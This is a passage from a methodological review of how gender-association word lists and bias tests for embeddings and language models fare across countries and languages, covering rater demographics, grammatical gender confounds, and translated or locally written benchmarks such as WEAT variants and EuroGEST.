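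Researchers elsewhere have adapted Bem's list to their own languages. Jankowiak, Naranowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotypically thinking*, used a Polish version to classify 148 people, about half of them women. Of these, 48 were "sex-typed", meaning women who fitted the feminine traits or men who fitted the masculine ones. Another 38 fitted the traits associated with the opposite sex, and the remaining 62 had many traits of both kinds or few of either.

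If the list separated Polish men from Polish women well, the first group should be much larger than the second, but a difference of 48 to 38 could easily be due to chance. The participants described themselves and did not judge what was desirable, so this doesn't show that Poles would reject Bem's labels. But it is a reason not to assume the labels describe how Polish men and women see themselves.

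### Occupations and other roles in ten languages

People might agree more about occupations than about traits, because they can judge an occupation partly by who they see doing it. In *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns*, Misersky, Gygax and colleagues (2013) tested up to 422 words for occupations and other roles, such as "bricklayers", "babysitters" and "cat owners". They asked 1,408 students who spoke Czech, English, French, German, Italian, Norwegian or Slovak to estimate what percentage of the people in each role were women. In languages with grammatical gender, the students saw both the masculine and the feminine form, because the masculine form alone might have made them think of men.

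The researchers ranked the roles by average estimate in each language and compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the correlations ranged from 0.86 for English and Slovak to 0.96 for Czech and Slovak. In *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns*, Gabriel, Kim and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in Chinese, Finnish and Russian and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between these languages.

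Even a correlation of 0.80 leaves room for many differences, and some could be noise, since individuals may guess or misread a word. Readers can estimate the noise in Gabriel and colleagues' study because half of the participants in each country saw a scale with women on the left, and the other half saw it reversed. The two halves' rankings had a correlation of 0.95 in Chinese, 0.98 in Finnish and 0.97 in Russian. The two halves of the Chinese sample agreed much better than the Chinese and Russian samples did, so most of the differences between languages must have a cause other than noise. It could be culture, translation, or the number of women who do each job.

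The number of women in a job clearly affects whether people rate it as male or female. Gabriel and colleagues report that Garnham, Doehren and Gygax had compared the estimates for 290 English role nouns with British statistics and found them accurate overall, with some notable exceptions. A dictionary that labels occupations by gender may therefore be right in one country and wrong in another because the number of women in those jobs differs, even if no one is prejudiced.

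Both studies probably overestimate how well such labels would apply in other countries. Misersky and colleagues started from English words that were likely to have equivalents in the other languages, which excludes jobs that exist in only one country. The raters were all students, and most were women. Students in Turku and Tomsk may have more in common with each other than with older or less educated people in their own countries.

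### Secretaries in India and the United States

More recent evidence comes from countries that most studies of gender bias leave out. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 adults: 205 in India, 260 in Kenya, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements and asked the questions in a Messenger chat. Participants could answer in English or a major local language (Hindi in India, Swahili in Kenya, and Hausa or Yoruba in Nigeria).

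The survey covered 12 occupations and ten domestic activities, such as shopping for groceries and caring for elderly relatives. For each one, participants said who did it most often in their country. The answers ranged from "almost always done by men" (−2) to "almost always done by women" (+2), with 0 for "equally". The researchers left out people who answered "don't know" and averaged the rest.

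People in all four countries linked caring for the elderly with women, and engineering and handicraft work with men. They differed most about service jobs, with India differing most from the other countries. Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indians associated them with men. Hairdressing was strongly associated with women in the United States and moderately so in Kenya and Nigeria, but was close to neutral in India. Waiting tables and tending bar were clearly associated with men in India and close to neutral elsewhere.

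Participants may have had different work in mind when they answered the question about hairdressing. It covered both hairdressers and beauticians, and Kazemi and colleagues note elsewhere that such work ranges from styling hair in parlours to roadside barbering. An Indian who thinks of a roadside barber and an American who thinks of a salon could rate the work differently and both be right. This makes it hard to separate the word's meaning from the rater's background, which helps determine what the word brings to mind.

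The researchers checked the answers against official labour statistics, which were available for two of the countries. Across the 12 occupations, the correlation with the statistics was 0.95 in the United States but only 0.42 in India, which was not statistically significant. For five formal occupations in India, including secretary, the correlation was 0.89. The mismatch came from informal work such as farming and handicrafts, where official surveys tend to miss many of the women.

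The undercounting of women is a plausible explanation, but also a convenient one, because it means treating the statistics as wrong wherever they disagree with the survey. The figure of 0.89 is also imprecise, since with only five occupations a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.99. No comparable statistics were available for Kenya or Nigeria. For domestic activities, the researchers found eight comparisons with outside surveys across the four countries, and the answers leaned the same way as those surveys in all eight.

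Thirty Americans are too few to detect small differences between countries. If individual answers vary by about one point, the average of 30 people will typically be off by about 0.2, which is accurate enough to tell a strongly female job from one that leans male. Facebook users also tend to be younger, more urban and more educated than the rest of the population. Only 47 Nigerians answered in Hausa, and 23% of them were women.

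Local people rated the roles, but the researchers chose which roles to include with experts on gender in developing countries, partly so that they could compare the countries. The researchers asked only who does the work, so the results don't show whether participants considered the division of labour unfair. People in a community might agree that women do nearly all the cooking but disagree about whether a story with a female cook is biased.

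### How language models compare with local ratings

Kazemi and colleagues then tested eight language models on the same 22 roles. Five were general-purpose, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout, and three were adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. The researchers first asked the models directly who typically does each kind of work in a particular country. They then asked, without mentioning gender, for pieces of media such as a script for a short video about an Indian person working as a doctor. Each piece scored −2 if its main character was a man, +2 if a woman and 0 if the gender was unclear.

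The direct answers of the five general-purpose models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the local ratings. When the eight models wrote media instead, their scores moved 0.72 points towards men (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.10) and agreed less with the survey. Cooks were 16% male in the general-purpose models' direct answers but 79% male in their scripts. The shift was largest in Hindi and Yoruba. It was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers asked in English about people in India, Kenya or Nigeria.

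The size of the shift depends on how one scores the direct answers. It was 0.72 when Kazemi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to place them on the five-point scale, and between 0.42 and 0.58 with three other scoring methods. Part of the shift also comes from comparing a five-point scale with one with only three values, though about three quarters of it remained when the researchers reduced both to three. The direction of the shift is therefore more certain than its size.

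Compared with the models' direct answers, the scripts had more men in 15 of the 22 roles but more women in the other seven, including legislators and doctors. Kazemi and colleagues explain that the direct answers for these seven were already so male that there was little room to shift further. That explains why the scores did not become more male, but it doesn't fully explain why the average for legislators moved towards women, from −1.44 to −0.66. The models may have tended to make characters male in the scripts while varying gender less from job to job.

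The local ratings affect how to interpret these results. If a model makes most Indian secretaries men, it has a male bias by the American ratings but agrees with the Indian participants. A list of "female occupations" from the United States would therefore wrongly flag the model as biased. Such a list would not account for the main result, however, because Kazemi and colleagues asked about the same roles both times and compared each model with itself.

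Training data may also affect a model's score. UlizaLlama3, a model for Swahili speakers, was the only one whose overall score moved towards women (by 0.26 points, on the border of statistical significance). Its developers had trained it further on conversations with users who were mostly pregnant women and new mothers. The score of N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model built on the same Llama model, moved 0.75 points towards men. The two models also differ in language, so the comparison doesn't prove that the conversations caused the difference.

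Matching local ratings is a questionable goal. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a model tuned to match them would repeat patterns that people in the country may be trying to change, while a model tuned for balance would impose its developers' values. The two goals can conflict. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 to represent the genders in a balanced way, the correlation between its stories and the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22.

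### Do women and men rate words differently?

Within a country, gender is the most obvious characteristic that might divide raters. Misersky and colleagues compared the average estimates of women and men in each of their seven languages and found no significant difference in any of them. The effect size in the table, $d$, is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. It follows from the published test value $t$ and the numbers of women and men:

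$$d=t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{women}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{men}}}}$$

A positive value means that women gave higher estimates of the share of women.

| Language | Women | Men | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 66 | 6 | 0.30 |
| English | 238 | 42 | −0.09 |
| French | 48 | 17 | 0.07 |
| German | 58 | 10 | 0.64 |
| Italian | 553 | 247 | 0.04 |
| Norwegian | 46 | 14 | −0.09 |
| Slovak | 51 | 9 | 0.35 |

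The three largest differences come from the three samples with the fewest men, as one would expect if they were noise. Only the Italian sample is large enough to rule out anything more than a small difference, and its difference is almost zero. The layout of the scale mattered more. In both English and Italian, people's estimates of the proportion of women were about 0.4 standard deviations higher when the scale had "100% women" on the left.

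These averages cover all the roles, so they can hide disagreements about particular words. If women gave higher estimates than men for nurses and lower ones for engineers, the differences would cancel out. Misersky and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that neither sex gives higher estimates overall, but not that they agree about each role.

Jankowiak and colleagues asked people to rate, on separate scales, how feminine and how masculine 240 Polish and 240 English nouns were. Some nouns were neutral, and others named things that stereotypes link with women or men, such as "doll", "kitchen", "gun" and "engine". The women gave more strongly stereotyped ratings than the men. Ratings were also more strongly stereotyped among people whose own traits fitted the stereotype of their sex.

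If women rate "doll" as more feminine and "gun" as more masculine than men do, both sexes still agree on which word is feminine and which is masculine. But more words would pass a fixed cut-off using women's ratings, so a dictionary built from them would be longer. For a researcher who counts how often a text's words match the dictionary, the effect could resemble the difference between the strict and loose versions of Roberts and Utych's dictionary.

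Kazemi and colleagues also tested whether the respondents' gender mattered. They compared the models with women's and men's answers separately in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the confidence intervals overlapped substantially for every model and country. With only 22 roles, the intervals are wide, so the comparison could have missed moderate differences.

### What an unbalanced group of raters does to a list

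In the largest set of English ratings used here, 72% of the raters were women. *The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) contains ratings of 5,553 words by 829 people at and around the University of Glasgow. About 33 people rated each word on a seven-point scale from feminine to masculine. The single average published for each word combines women's and men's ratings.

The imbalance probably matters less than it seems. If women make up 70% of a word's raters and their average rating differs from the men's by a full point, the published average will be only 0.2 points from that of an evenly split group. This is enough to change the label of a word close to the cut-off, but not of one like "beard". For 336 words, the Glasgow ratings correlated at 0.96 with an earlier set by Crawford and colleagues, which suggests that the results are not peculiar to one group of students.

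The gender-balanced Dutch ratings in *Semantic gender*, by Vankrunkelsven, Yang and colleagues (2024), correlated well with English ratings. Dutch and English speakers therefore seem to share many gender associations, and the Dutch ratings did not simply follow grammatical gender.

The Glasgow raters also tended to rate positive words as more feminine, with a correlation of −0.42 between ratings of positivity and masculinity. Roberts and Utych found the same tendency among American raters, so recruiting people from both countries would not remove it.

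Most dictionaries give each word a single score, even if it has several meanings. Scott and colleagues addressed this by having some people rate 379 such words alone and others rate them with an explanation, such as "ball (dance)" or "ball (sphere)". A dictionary could store a separate score for each meaning, but a program would still have to work out which one the writer intended.

### Group differences and individual differences

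Two people can give a word the same gender rating and still understand it differently. In *Common words, uncommon meanings*, De Deyne, Warner and Perfors (2023) studied 42 nouns from the Glasgow list, a third of them feminine, a third masculine and a third neutral. In their first experiment, 36 men and 65 women at the University of Melbourne wrote down three adjectives for each noun. In the second, 43 men and 45 women rated how strongly they associated given adjectives with each noun.

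To separate group differences from noise, the researchers measured the gap between men's and women's answers, then randomly reassigned the gender labels 1,000 times. They counted a word as different only if the real gap was larger than nearly all the random ones. This happened for 12 of the 42 words in the first experiment and 13 in the second, whereas chance alone would produce about two in each. The paper's lists for the two experiments have eight words in common, although the number given in its text is seven. Unrelated lists would be expected to share about four.

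One of the eight was "oblivion". Women associated it more with "unaware" and "unconscious", and men with "destructive" and "dead". The words also included "slime", which the Glasgow raters had rated neutral, so a neutral rating does not guarantee that men and women associate a word with the same things.

De Deyne and colleagues then used a program to group people with similar answers, regardless of gender. For 29 of the 42 words, one group was enough. The other 13 words needed several groups, but most of these mixed women and men. Only six of the 62 groups across all the words showed any evidence of being mainly male or mainly female, and that evidence was weak for five of them. People of the same gender can therefore disagree about what a word means, and dividing raters into women and men misses much of that disagreement.

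Men and women seem to differ even less often in how pleasant they find words. De Deyne and colleagues cite an estimate from a large English dataset that men and women differ on fewer than 100 words, or 0.8%, most of them related to subjects such as sex, family and violence. A list of gendered words is likely to contain an unusually high share of these, because family words and insults are common on such lists.

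Recruiting equal numbers of women and men is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make up for having no raters from a particular country. A gender-balanced panel of Americans would probably still have labelled "secretary" feminine, which the Indian participants did not.

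## What happens when word lists cross languages

The English word "secretary" has no gender, but Spanish uses *secretario* for a man and *secretaria* for a woman. A translator must therefore either choose a gender or include both forms in the word list. Researchers have translated English lists into dozens of languages and compared the scores, so the effects of these choices can be mistaken for differences between cultures.

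### What translation does to a list

In *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*, Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021) adapted Bolukbasi and colleagues' word lists to measure gender bias in nine language editions of Wikipedia. They had to drop six of the ten word pairs that define the gender direction in English.

One of the six dropped pairs was she–he. Farsi and Wolof use the same pronoun for both, and German *sie* can mean "she", "they" or, in lowercased text, "you". Her–his was dropped partly because a French possessive agrees with the thing owned, so *sa maison* can mean "his house" or "her house". "Gal" and "guy" have no counterparts in Urdu or Arabic.

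Names were a problem because they reveal more than gender. "Mary" is an ordinary name in American news, but in an Urdu article it would probably refer to a foreigner or a Christian. Replacing it with a typical Urdu name would mean deciding whose names are typical, so Chen and colleagues dropped the Mary–John pair too.

Some English words correspond to several words in another language. Chinese, for example, has separate words for older and younger sisters, and for maternal and paternal grandmothers. Conversely, the French word *fille* means both "girl" and "daughter". The researchers cut the list of occupations from 327 to 32, mainly to save work, and left out "bartender" because the job is illegal in some countries.

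The shortened lists showed no statistically significant difference from the originals when tested on the English Wikipedia. This is only mildly reassuring, because a test with 32 occupations can miss a moderate difference, and none of the translation problems arise in English. In Chinese, the new pairs did not produce one dominant direction, and "father" and "son" came out as female.

When an occupation has a masculine and a feminine form, researchers also need a rule for combining the two scores. In the German Wikipedia, *Wissenschaftler* (male scientist) scored −0.06, or slightly male, and *Wissenschaftlerin* (female scientist) scored 0.32, or strongly female. Their simple average is 0.13, which makes science look like a female occupation. But the masculine form occurs 32,467 times and the feminine only 1,354 times, and an average weighted by frequency is −0.04, or slightly male. Chen and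 colleagues preferred the weighted average, partly because it made the languages with grammatical gender look more like English and Farsi. That is a questionable reason, since the study was meant to find out whether the languages are alike.

### How grammar gets mistaken for bias

Nouns for objects cause a less obvious problem. In a language with grammatical gender, other words change form to agree with the noun. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) gives an example from Italian, where the word for "long" is *lungo* with the masculine noun *viaggio* (journey) but *lunga* with the feminine noun *gita* (trip). An embedding learns from neighbouring words, so it places *viaggio* nearer to other masculine nouns and *gita* nearer to other feminine ones. Words for men also appear with masculine forms,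 so masculine nouns for objects end up closer to words for men.

In an Italian embedding, *secolo* (century, grammatically masculine) leaned male by 0.073 and *zuppa* (soup, grammatically feminine) leaned female by 0.079. In a comparable English embedding, "manager" leaned male by 0.06 and "nurse" leaned female by 0.10. The Italian word for century therefore leaned about as male as the English word "manager", even though people don't associate centuries with men.

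Gonen and colleagues measured the effect with 529 pairs of nouns for things. In Italian, the average similarity was 0.442 for pairs with the same gender and 0.385 for pairs with different genders, a gap of 0.057. The gap was only 0.009 for the English translations of the same pairs, so most of it comes from grammar. The German result is less clear because the gap was 0.076 in German and still 0.043 in the English translations, which shows that German nouns that share a gender are often more similar in meaning too.

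McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, tested whether this affects WEAT. They trained embeddings on film and television subtitles in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, then chose nouns for objects that have opposite genders in German and Spanish. The word for "sun", for example, is masculine in Spanish (*el sol*) and feminine in German (*die Sonne*), while the word for "moon" is the reverse. In both languages the masculine nouns lay closer to words for men and the feminine nouns closer to words for women, with an effect size of 1.9 out of a possible 2. Cultural associations with the objects could hardly explain this, because the same objects were associated with men in one language and women in the other.

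The link between men and careers was weaker. It was significant in English and Dutch, which do not divide nouns into masculine and feminine, but not in German or Spanish. When the researchers used only masculine nouns for careers and families, the link disappeared in both German and Spanish. Their subtitle collections had fewer than three million words per language, so the effect sizes may differ in embeddings trained on more text.

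### A worked example in Spanish

The invented English example earlier in this report used "salary" and "office" as career words and "home" and "wedding" as family words. Each has more than one reasonable Spanish translation, and the alternatives often differ in grammatical gender. *Casamiento*, a common word for a wedding in Argentina, is masculine, while *boda*, the word most people in Spain would use, is feminine.

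Suppose that Spanish speakers link these ideas with men and women exactly as in the English example, and that grammatical gender adds 0.07 to the score of each masculine noun and subtracts 0.07 from the score of each feminine one. An effect of 0.07 is close to the size of the Italian scores for "century" and "soup". The table shows the associations for two possible translations. A positive number means the word is closer to men.

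| English word | English score | Translation A | Score | Translation B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salary | +0.08 | *salario* (masc.) | +0.15 | *paga* (fem.) | +0.01 |
| office | +0.04 | *despacho* (masc.) | +0.11 | *oficina* (fem.) | −0.03 |
| home | −0.04 | *casa* (fem.) | −0.11 | *hogar* (masc.) | +0.03 |
| wedding | −0.08 | *boda* (fem.) | −0.15 | *casamiento* (masc.) | −0.01 |
| **Test statistic** | 0.24 | | 0.52 | | −0.04 |
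| **Effect size** | 1.90 | | 1.98 | | −0.89 |

Translation A more than doubles the test statistic and Translation B reverses its sign, even though the underlying stereotype is the same. The effect size barely rises under Translation A because it was already close to its maximum of 2.

A translator can cancel the effect of grammatical gender on the test statistic by choosing one masculine and one feminine noun for each category, such as *salario* and *oficina* for careers and *hogar* and *boda* for families. The statistic then returns to 0.24, but the effect size falls to 1.11 because its formula divides by the spread of the scores, which grammatical gender has widened. A careful translation can therefore produce a smaller effect size in Spanish than in English even when the stereotype is equally strong in both.

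### Removing grammar from the measurement

One remedy is lemmatisation, which reduces every word to its dictionary form before training, so that *lungo* and *lunga* become the same word. When McCurdy and Serbetçi did this, the test statistic for grammatical gender fell from more than 2 to less than 0.2. But they also merged "he" and "she", and the link between men and careers became weaker in English, which has no grammatical gender to remove. The method therefore seems to remove some of the social bias that researchers want to measure.

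Gonen and colleagues first tried Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for removing bias, which sets each noun's score on the gender direction to zero. This shrank the Italian gap only from 0.057 to 0.049, so most of the grammatical information remained elsewhere in the vectors. They got much better results by neutralising gender in the surrounding words during training and leaving the nouns unchanged, but they still had to make separate adjustments for each language. For example, the software they used to analyse Italian treated the masculine and feminine forms of one common word as unrelated.

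Another approach is to find two directions in the embedding. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) describes how to do this in Spanish. Most nouns for things, such as "water", have no partner of the other gender, so researchers cannot subtract matched pairs as they would with "she" and "he". They instead look for the direction $g$ that best separates masculine from feminine nouns, then remove it from the direction $d$ that they found with words for women and men. If $g$ has length 1, the remaining social direction is:

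$$d_s=d-(d\cdot g)\,g$$

A word's position along $d_s$ should then reflect only social gender. The separation cannot be perfect, because some objects may really have gendered associations. Xiao and Li (2026) note in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* that Spanish literature often gives the moon feminine traits, such as softness, and the sun masculine ones, such as strength. Psychologists disagree about whether grammar itself creates such associations. Boroditsky and colleagues reported evidence that it does in German and Spanish speakers, but in 2014 Mickan and colleagues failed to replicate one of the Boroditsky group's experiments.

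Xiao and Li extended this approach to newer models, in which a word's vector depends on its sentence. They put about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns into neutral template sentences and found that grammatical and social gender are still mixed together. They isolated the grammatical direction most cleanly with their simplest method, which subtracts the average vector for feminine nouns from the average for masculine nouns.

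### Translated, corrected and rewritten tests

Researchers have adapted WEAT to other languages in three main ways, from correcting a machine translation to asking speakers to write new lists.

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, machine-translated the lists into six languages and had native speakers correct the translations. They included both forms when a translation revealed gender, as German *Freund* and *Freundin* (male and female friend) do. They left the English first names unchanged and dropped four tests because most of the American names were missing from the other languages' embeddings. The table shows the effect sizes for the three gender tests in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

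| Test | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Croatian | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names: career or family | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| Mathematics and arts: male or female words | 1.30 | 0.46* | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.72* | 0.59* | −0.88 |
| Science and arts: male or female words | 1.30 | 0.05* | 1.16 | 0.10* | 0.13* | 0.37* | 1.72 |

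The names were English ones, such as "Paul" and "Lisa", which may make the results for names look more universal than they are. In the Russian and Turkish Wikipedias, these names presumably refer mostly to foreigners, so the high scores may partly reflect how those editions write about people from English-speaking countries.

Lauscher and Glavaš took the low German scores as a sign that German texts are less biased, but grammar may explain the scores instead. The German words for algebra and geometry are feminine, which would link mathematics more closely with women, while the word for dance, one of the arts, is masculine. In Spanish, the usual words for geometry, poetry and dance are all feminine, so grammar would have less effect on the comparison. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it cannot account for the results in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender but linked science with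 men and mathematics with women. The original English tests for science and mathematics differ in the words they use for men and women, which may explain the reversal.

In *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues adapted the tests further. Their collection, WEATHub, covers 24 languages besides English. Native speakers corrected machine translations, supplied gendered forms and alternative translations, and added five local words to each category. The Danish annotator, for example, added "chamomile" and "rose hip" to the flowers. The lists were no longer the same length, so the researchers replaced the sums in the WEAT statistic with averages.

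In German, the researchers found a significant gender bias with Google Translate's words, but it was no longer significant when they used the human translations together with the local and gendered words. They made these changes at the same time, so it is unclear which one changed the result. The result also doesn't prove that the bias was an error, because gendered forms can add spread and lower the effect size, as in the Spanish example.

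Elsewhere the human translations usually produced larger effects than the machine translations, including in all six tests in Korean. Mukherjee and colleagues count this in favour of human translation. Mistranslated words would tend to weaken the measured association, but a larger effect is not necessarily more accurate.

A good list also doesn't help much if the results change with the way word vectors are extracted from the model. In Tagalog, nine extraction methods gave effect sizes from −0.65 to 0.84 on the mathematics and arts test. A model trained only on Tagalog linked mathematics with women, and the Tagalog annotator said that people in the Philippines tend to do the same. The multilingual model's only significant result was in the opposite direction. One annotator's opinion isn't conclusive, but it means that a score that looks wrong to an English speaker may be correct.

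### Lists written afresh

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, went furthest by not translating word lists at all. Their collection, CA-WEAT, is quite informative about how to make lists. However, it covers only flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons, and whether people find them pleasant, so it is only indirectly relevant to gender.

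For the original English lists, college students in Maryland and Illinois named flowers and weapons in 30 seconds, and students in Ohio rated words for pleasantness. Psychologists then picked words that were familiar and had only one meaning. A translated word may be unfamiliar or have more than one meaning. In the Spanish version, the weapon "blade" became *hoja*, which can also mean a sheet of paper. Translation also shortened the list of instruments, because "fiddle" and "violin" both became *violín*.

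España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño asked volunteers to write lists of 25 words that were common in their own culture. They analysed 82 sets of lists in nine languages, including 24 in Italian and 24 in German. The translated lists generally gave larger effects than the volunteers' lists, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The variation within each language was more striking. Five speakers of American English wrote lists for the same categories, and in one embedding three of the five lists gave results consistent with no preference for flowers over insects. In Italian, the translated list's score fell within the range of scores from the 24 Italian volunteers' lists. A difference between two languages may therefore be no larger than the difference between two speakers of the same language.

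Lists of gender-marked words could vary less than lists of flowers, because there are few common words for "mother" but thousands of flowers to choose from. Lists of gender-associated words probably vary more.

### Stereotypes in 30 European languages

Newer tests use sentences instead of single words but have the same problems. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) starts from 3,565 English sentences that Pikuliak and colleagues wrote in 2024 to represent 16 stereotypes, such as "women are emotional" and "men are leaders". Each sentence is gender-neutral in English, but many become gendered in translation. In Slovak, "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* if the speaker is a man and *Som emotívna* if the speaker is a woman.

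Rowe and colleagues translated every sentence twice with Google Translate, once after "The man said" and once after "The woman said". If the two translations differed by no more than two letters in one word, the researchers kept both as a masculine and a feminine version. If the translations were identical, they used the opening phrase to show the gender. Professional translators checked 100 sentences per language and agreed with 95.9% of the gender labels.

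The test compares how probable a model finds each version. Models often prefer masculine forms whatever the topic, partly because these are more common in their training data, so the raw preference says little about stereotypes. The researchers therefore averaged the masculine preference over sentences with masculine stereotypes ($q_m$) and over sentences with feminine ones ($q_f$), and divided one by the other:

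$$g_s=\frac{q_m}{q_f}$$

If a model's average masculine preference is 0.66 for the masculine stereotypes and 0.60 for the feminine ones, $g_s$ is 1.1. A value above 1 means the model follows the stereotypes, even if it prefers masculine forms for both.

All 24 models showed gender stereotyping on average. Across the 30 languages, they most strongly linked women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being strong, tough, professional and leaders. For three of the 16 stereotypes, including "women are weak", the link was weak or reversed. Some results varied by language. In Czech, three models linked childishness with women, although the stereotype tested was "men are childish". In Slovenian, the same three models clearly linked weakness with women.

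Xiao and Li object that EuroGEST treats grammatical and social gender as the same thing. The objection is less serious because the sentences describe people rather than objects. In gendered translations of "I am emotional", the adjective's ending shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman, and dividing by $q_f$ removes a general preference for masculine forms. The choice of stereotypes is a bigger limitation. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 may fit English-speaking countries best, so the test can show that these stereotypes are widespread but cannot detect others that are specific to one country, such as Latvia.

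### Posts that people wrote in their own language

In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) translated only the search terms, then used them to find Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Three native speakers all had to agree that a post contained a stereotype. The final set has 12,000 posts about gender, race and religion, with 1,000 for each combination of topic and language.

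Sun left linked gaps for the pronoun and the job title so that the model could not infer the gender from the form of the job title. In a Spanish sentence about working in a technology company, the model chooses between two grammatical pairs, *Él* with *ingeniero* (he, engineer) and *Ella* with *ingeniera* (she, engineer).

Each model answered every item ten times. If it chose the stereotypical option $X$ times, the item's score is:

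$$B=\frac{2\,|X-5|}{10}$$

A score of 0 means an even split and 1 means the same answer every time. Because the formula ignores the sign, a model that always rejects the stereotype scores 1, just like a model that always accepts it. The score therefore measures how one-sided the choices are, not whether they follow the stereotype. Choosing by coin flip would still give an average score of about 0.246, because ten flips usually don't split evenly.

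For gender, the averages over six models were 0.247 in English, 0.250 in French, 0.285 in German and 0.310 in Spanish. The posts differ in topic and wording as well as language, so the higher Spanish average doesn't necessarily mean that the models are more biased in Spanish. Within English, posts from Australian forums averaged 0.294 and posts from Canadian forums 0.200. That gap is larger than the one between English and Spanish, so the source of the posts may matter at least as much as the language.

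The search terms also came from English and included "caring", "emotional" and "domineering". Local writers supplied the sentences, but the English terms limited which stereotypes the search could find. Sun tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three small open models, all old by late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### One questionnaire in four languages

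*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, the study that asked models to rate a newly hired candidate, used the same questions in every language, mostly in the official translations of the personality questionnaire. The largest differences were in emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The table shows how much more emotional each model rated female candidates than male ones, in standard deviations. The last row shows the difference between women's and men's self-ratings in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong.

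| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| People's self-reports | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

In Korean, Claude's difference between women and men was five times the human figure. The researchers say that models developed mainly for English generally exaggerate stereotypes in other languages. The table supports this only when the models are compared with humans. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a smaller difference in Korean than in English, but the human difference in Korean was smaller still.

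The researchers acknowledge that the human figures are also an imperfect standard. The models guessed a stranger's personality from one fact, whereas the people described themselves. A Korean asked to guess about an unknown woman might also exaggerate, but the study has no data on this. The units also differ, because a standard deviation for people reflects how much individuals vary, while for a model it reflects how much its answers vary when it repeats the same task. If a model's answers vary little, even a modest difference between women and men will look large.

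The most important finding for word lists is that translation changed which of the 16 statements about emotionality the models treated as most gendered, as well as the overall size of the difference between the sexes. For each model, the researchers ranked the statements by how strongly the answers depended on the candidate's sex, then compared the rankings between languages. The average correlation was only 0.436, where 1 would mean the same order in every language.

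Part of this reshuffling is probably noise. HyperCLOVA X's English answers barely differed between women and men, so the order of its statements was bound to be close to random. With 400 answers for each sex, chance typically shifts a difference by about 0.07. But noise cannot explain the change in one statement about sentimentality, which had a difference of 0.09 in Syn-Pro's English answers and 0.80 in its Japanese ones.

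Claude's rankings of the 16 statements correlated at 0.83 between English and Japanese but only 0.26 between English and Korean, although its differences were large in all three languages. With so few statements, the true English-Korean correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. If the rankings really differ that much between English and Korean, a short list of the most gendered English statements would miss some of the most gendered Korean ones.

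### Comparability or local fit

Rewriting a word list for each language helps researchers measure bias well, because the list can use words and stereotypes that its speakers actually use. But it also makes comparisons between languages less fair, because the measure changes along with the language.

*Insights from a Disaggregated Analysis of Kinds of Biases* (Ivetta, Maina and Benotti, 2025) analyses sentences that Fort and colleagues adapted to nine languages and cultures. One American sentence says that a woman who lives in a slum won't have nice plants, and its counterpart says the same of a woman who lives in a villa. In the Argentine version, the slum is a *villa*, which means a shanty town there, so a literal translation would have reversed the test. The French version names a poor district near Paris instead of a slum.

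The stereotype that women can't drive carried over easily to all nine languages, but others did not. Ivetta and colleagues found that the adapted sentences did not always keep the original type of bias. If a sentence about gender becomes one about social class, the gender scores in the two languages are no longer based on the same stereotypes.

Keeping the sentences the same doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) wrote sentence pairs about stereotypes in Indonesia and had native speakers refine translations into three local languages. For 68 pairs about social and family roles, Llama 3.1 8B gave the stereotypical sentence a higher probability 72% of the time in Indonesian, 60% in Sundanese, 43% in Javanese and 34% in Makasar. The model may have different stereotypes in each language, but it was probably also trained on very little Makasar,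 so its preferences there could depend on which words it recognises.

A researcher can reduce the conflict by building the list in two parts, one with words that work in every language under study and one with local words. If each part is scored separately, readers can use the shared words to compare languages and the local words to see what the shared ones miss. WEATHub's additions would allow separate scores, but the German result combines them with other changes. Clear records would also help. Gamboa and colleagues found that only about a third of the multilingual tests they reviewed came with an explanation of the cultural questions behind them.

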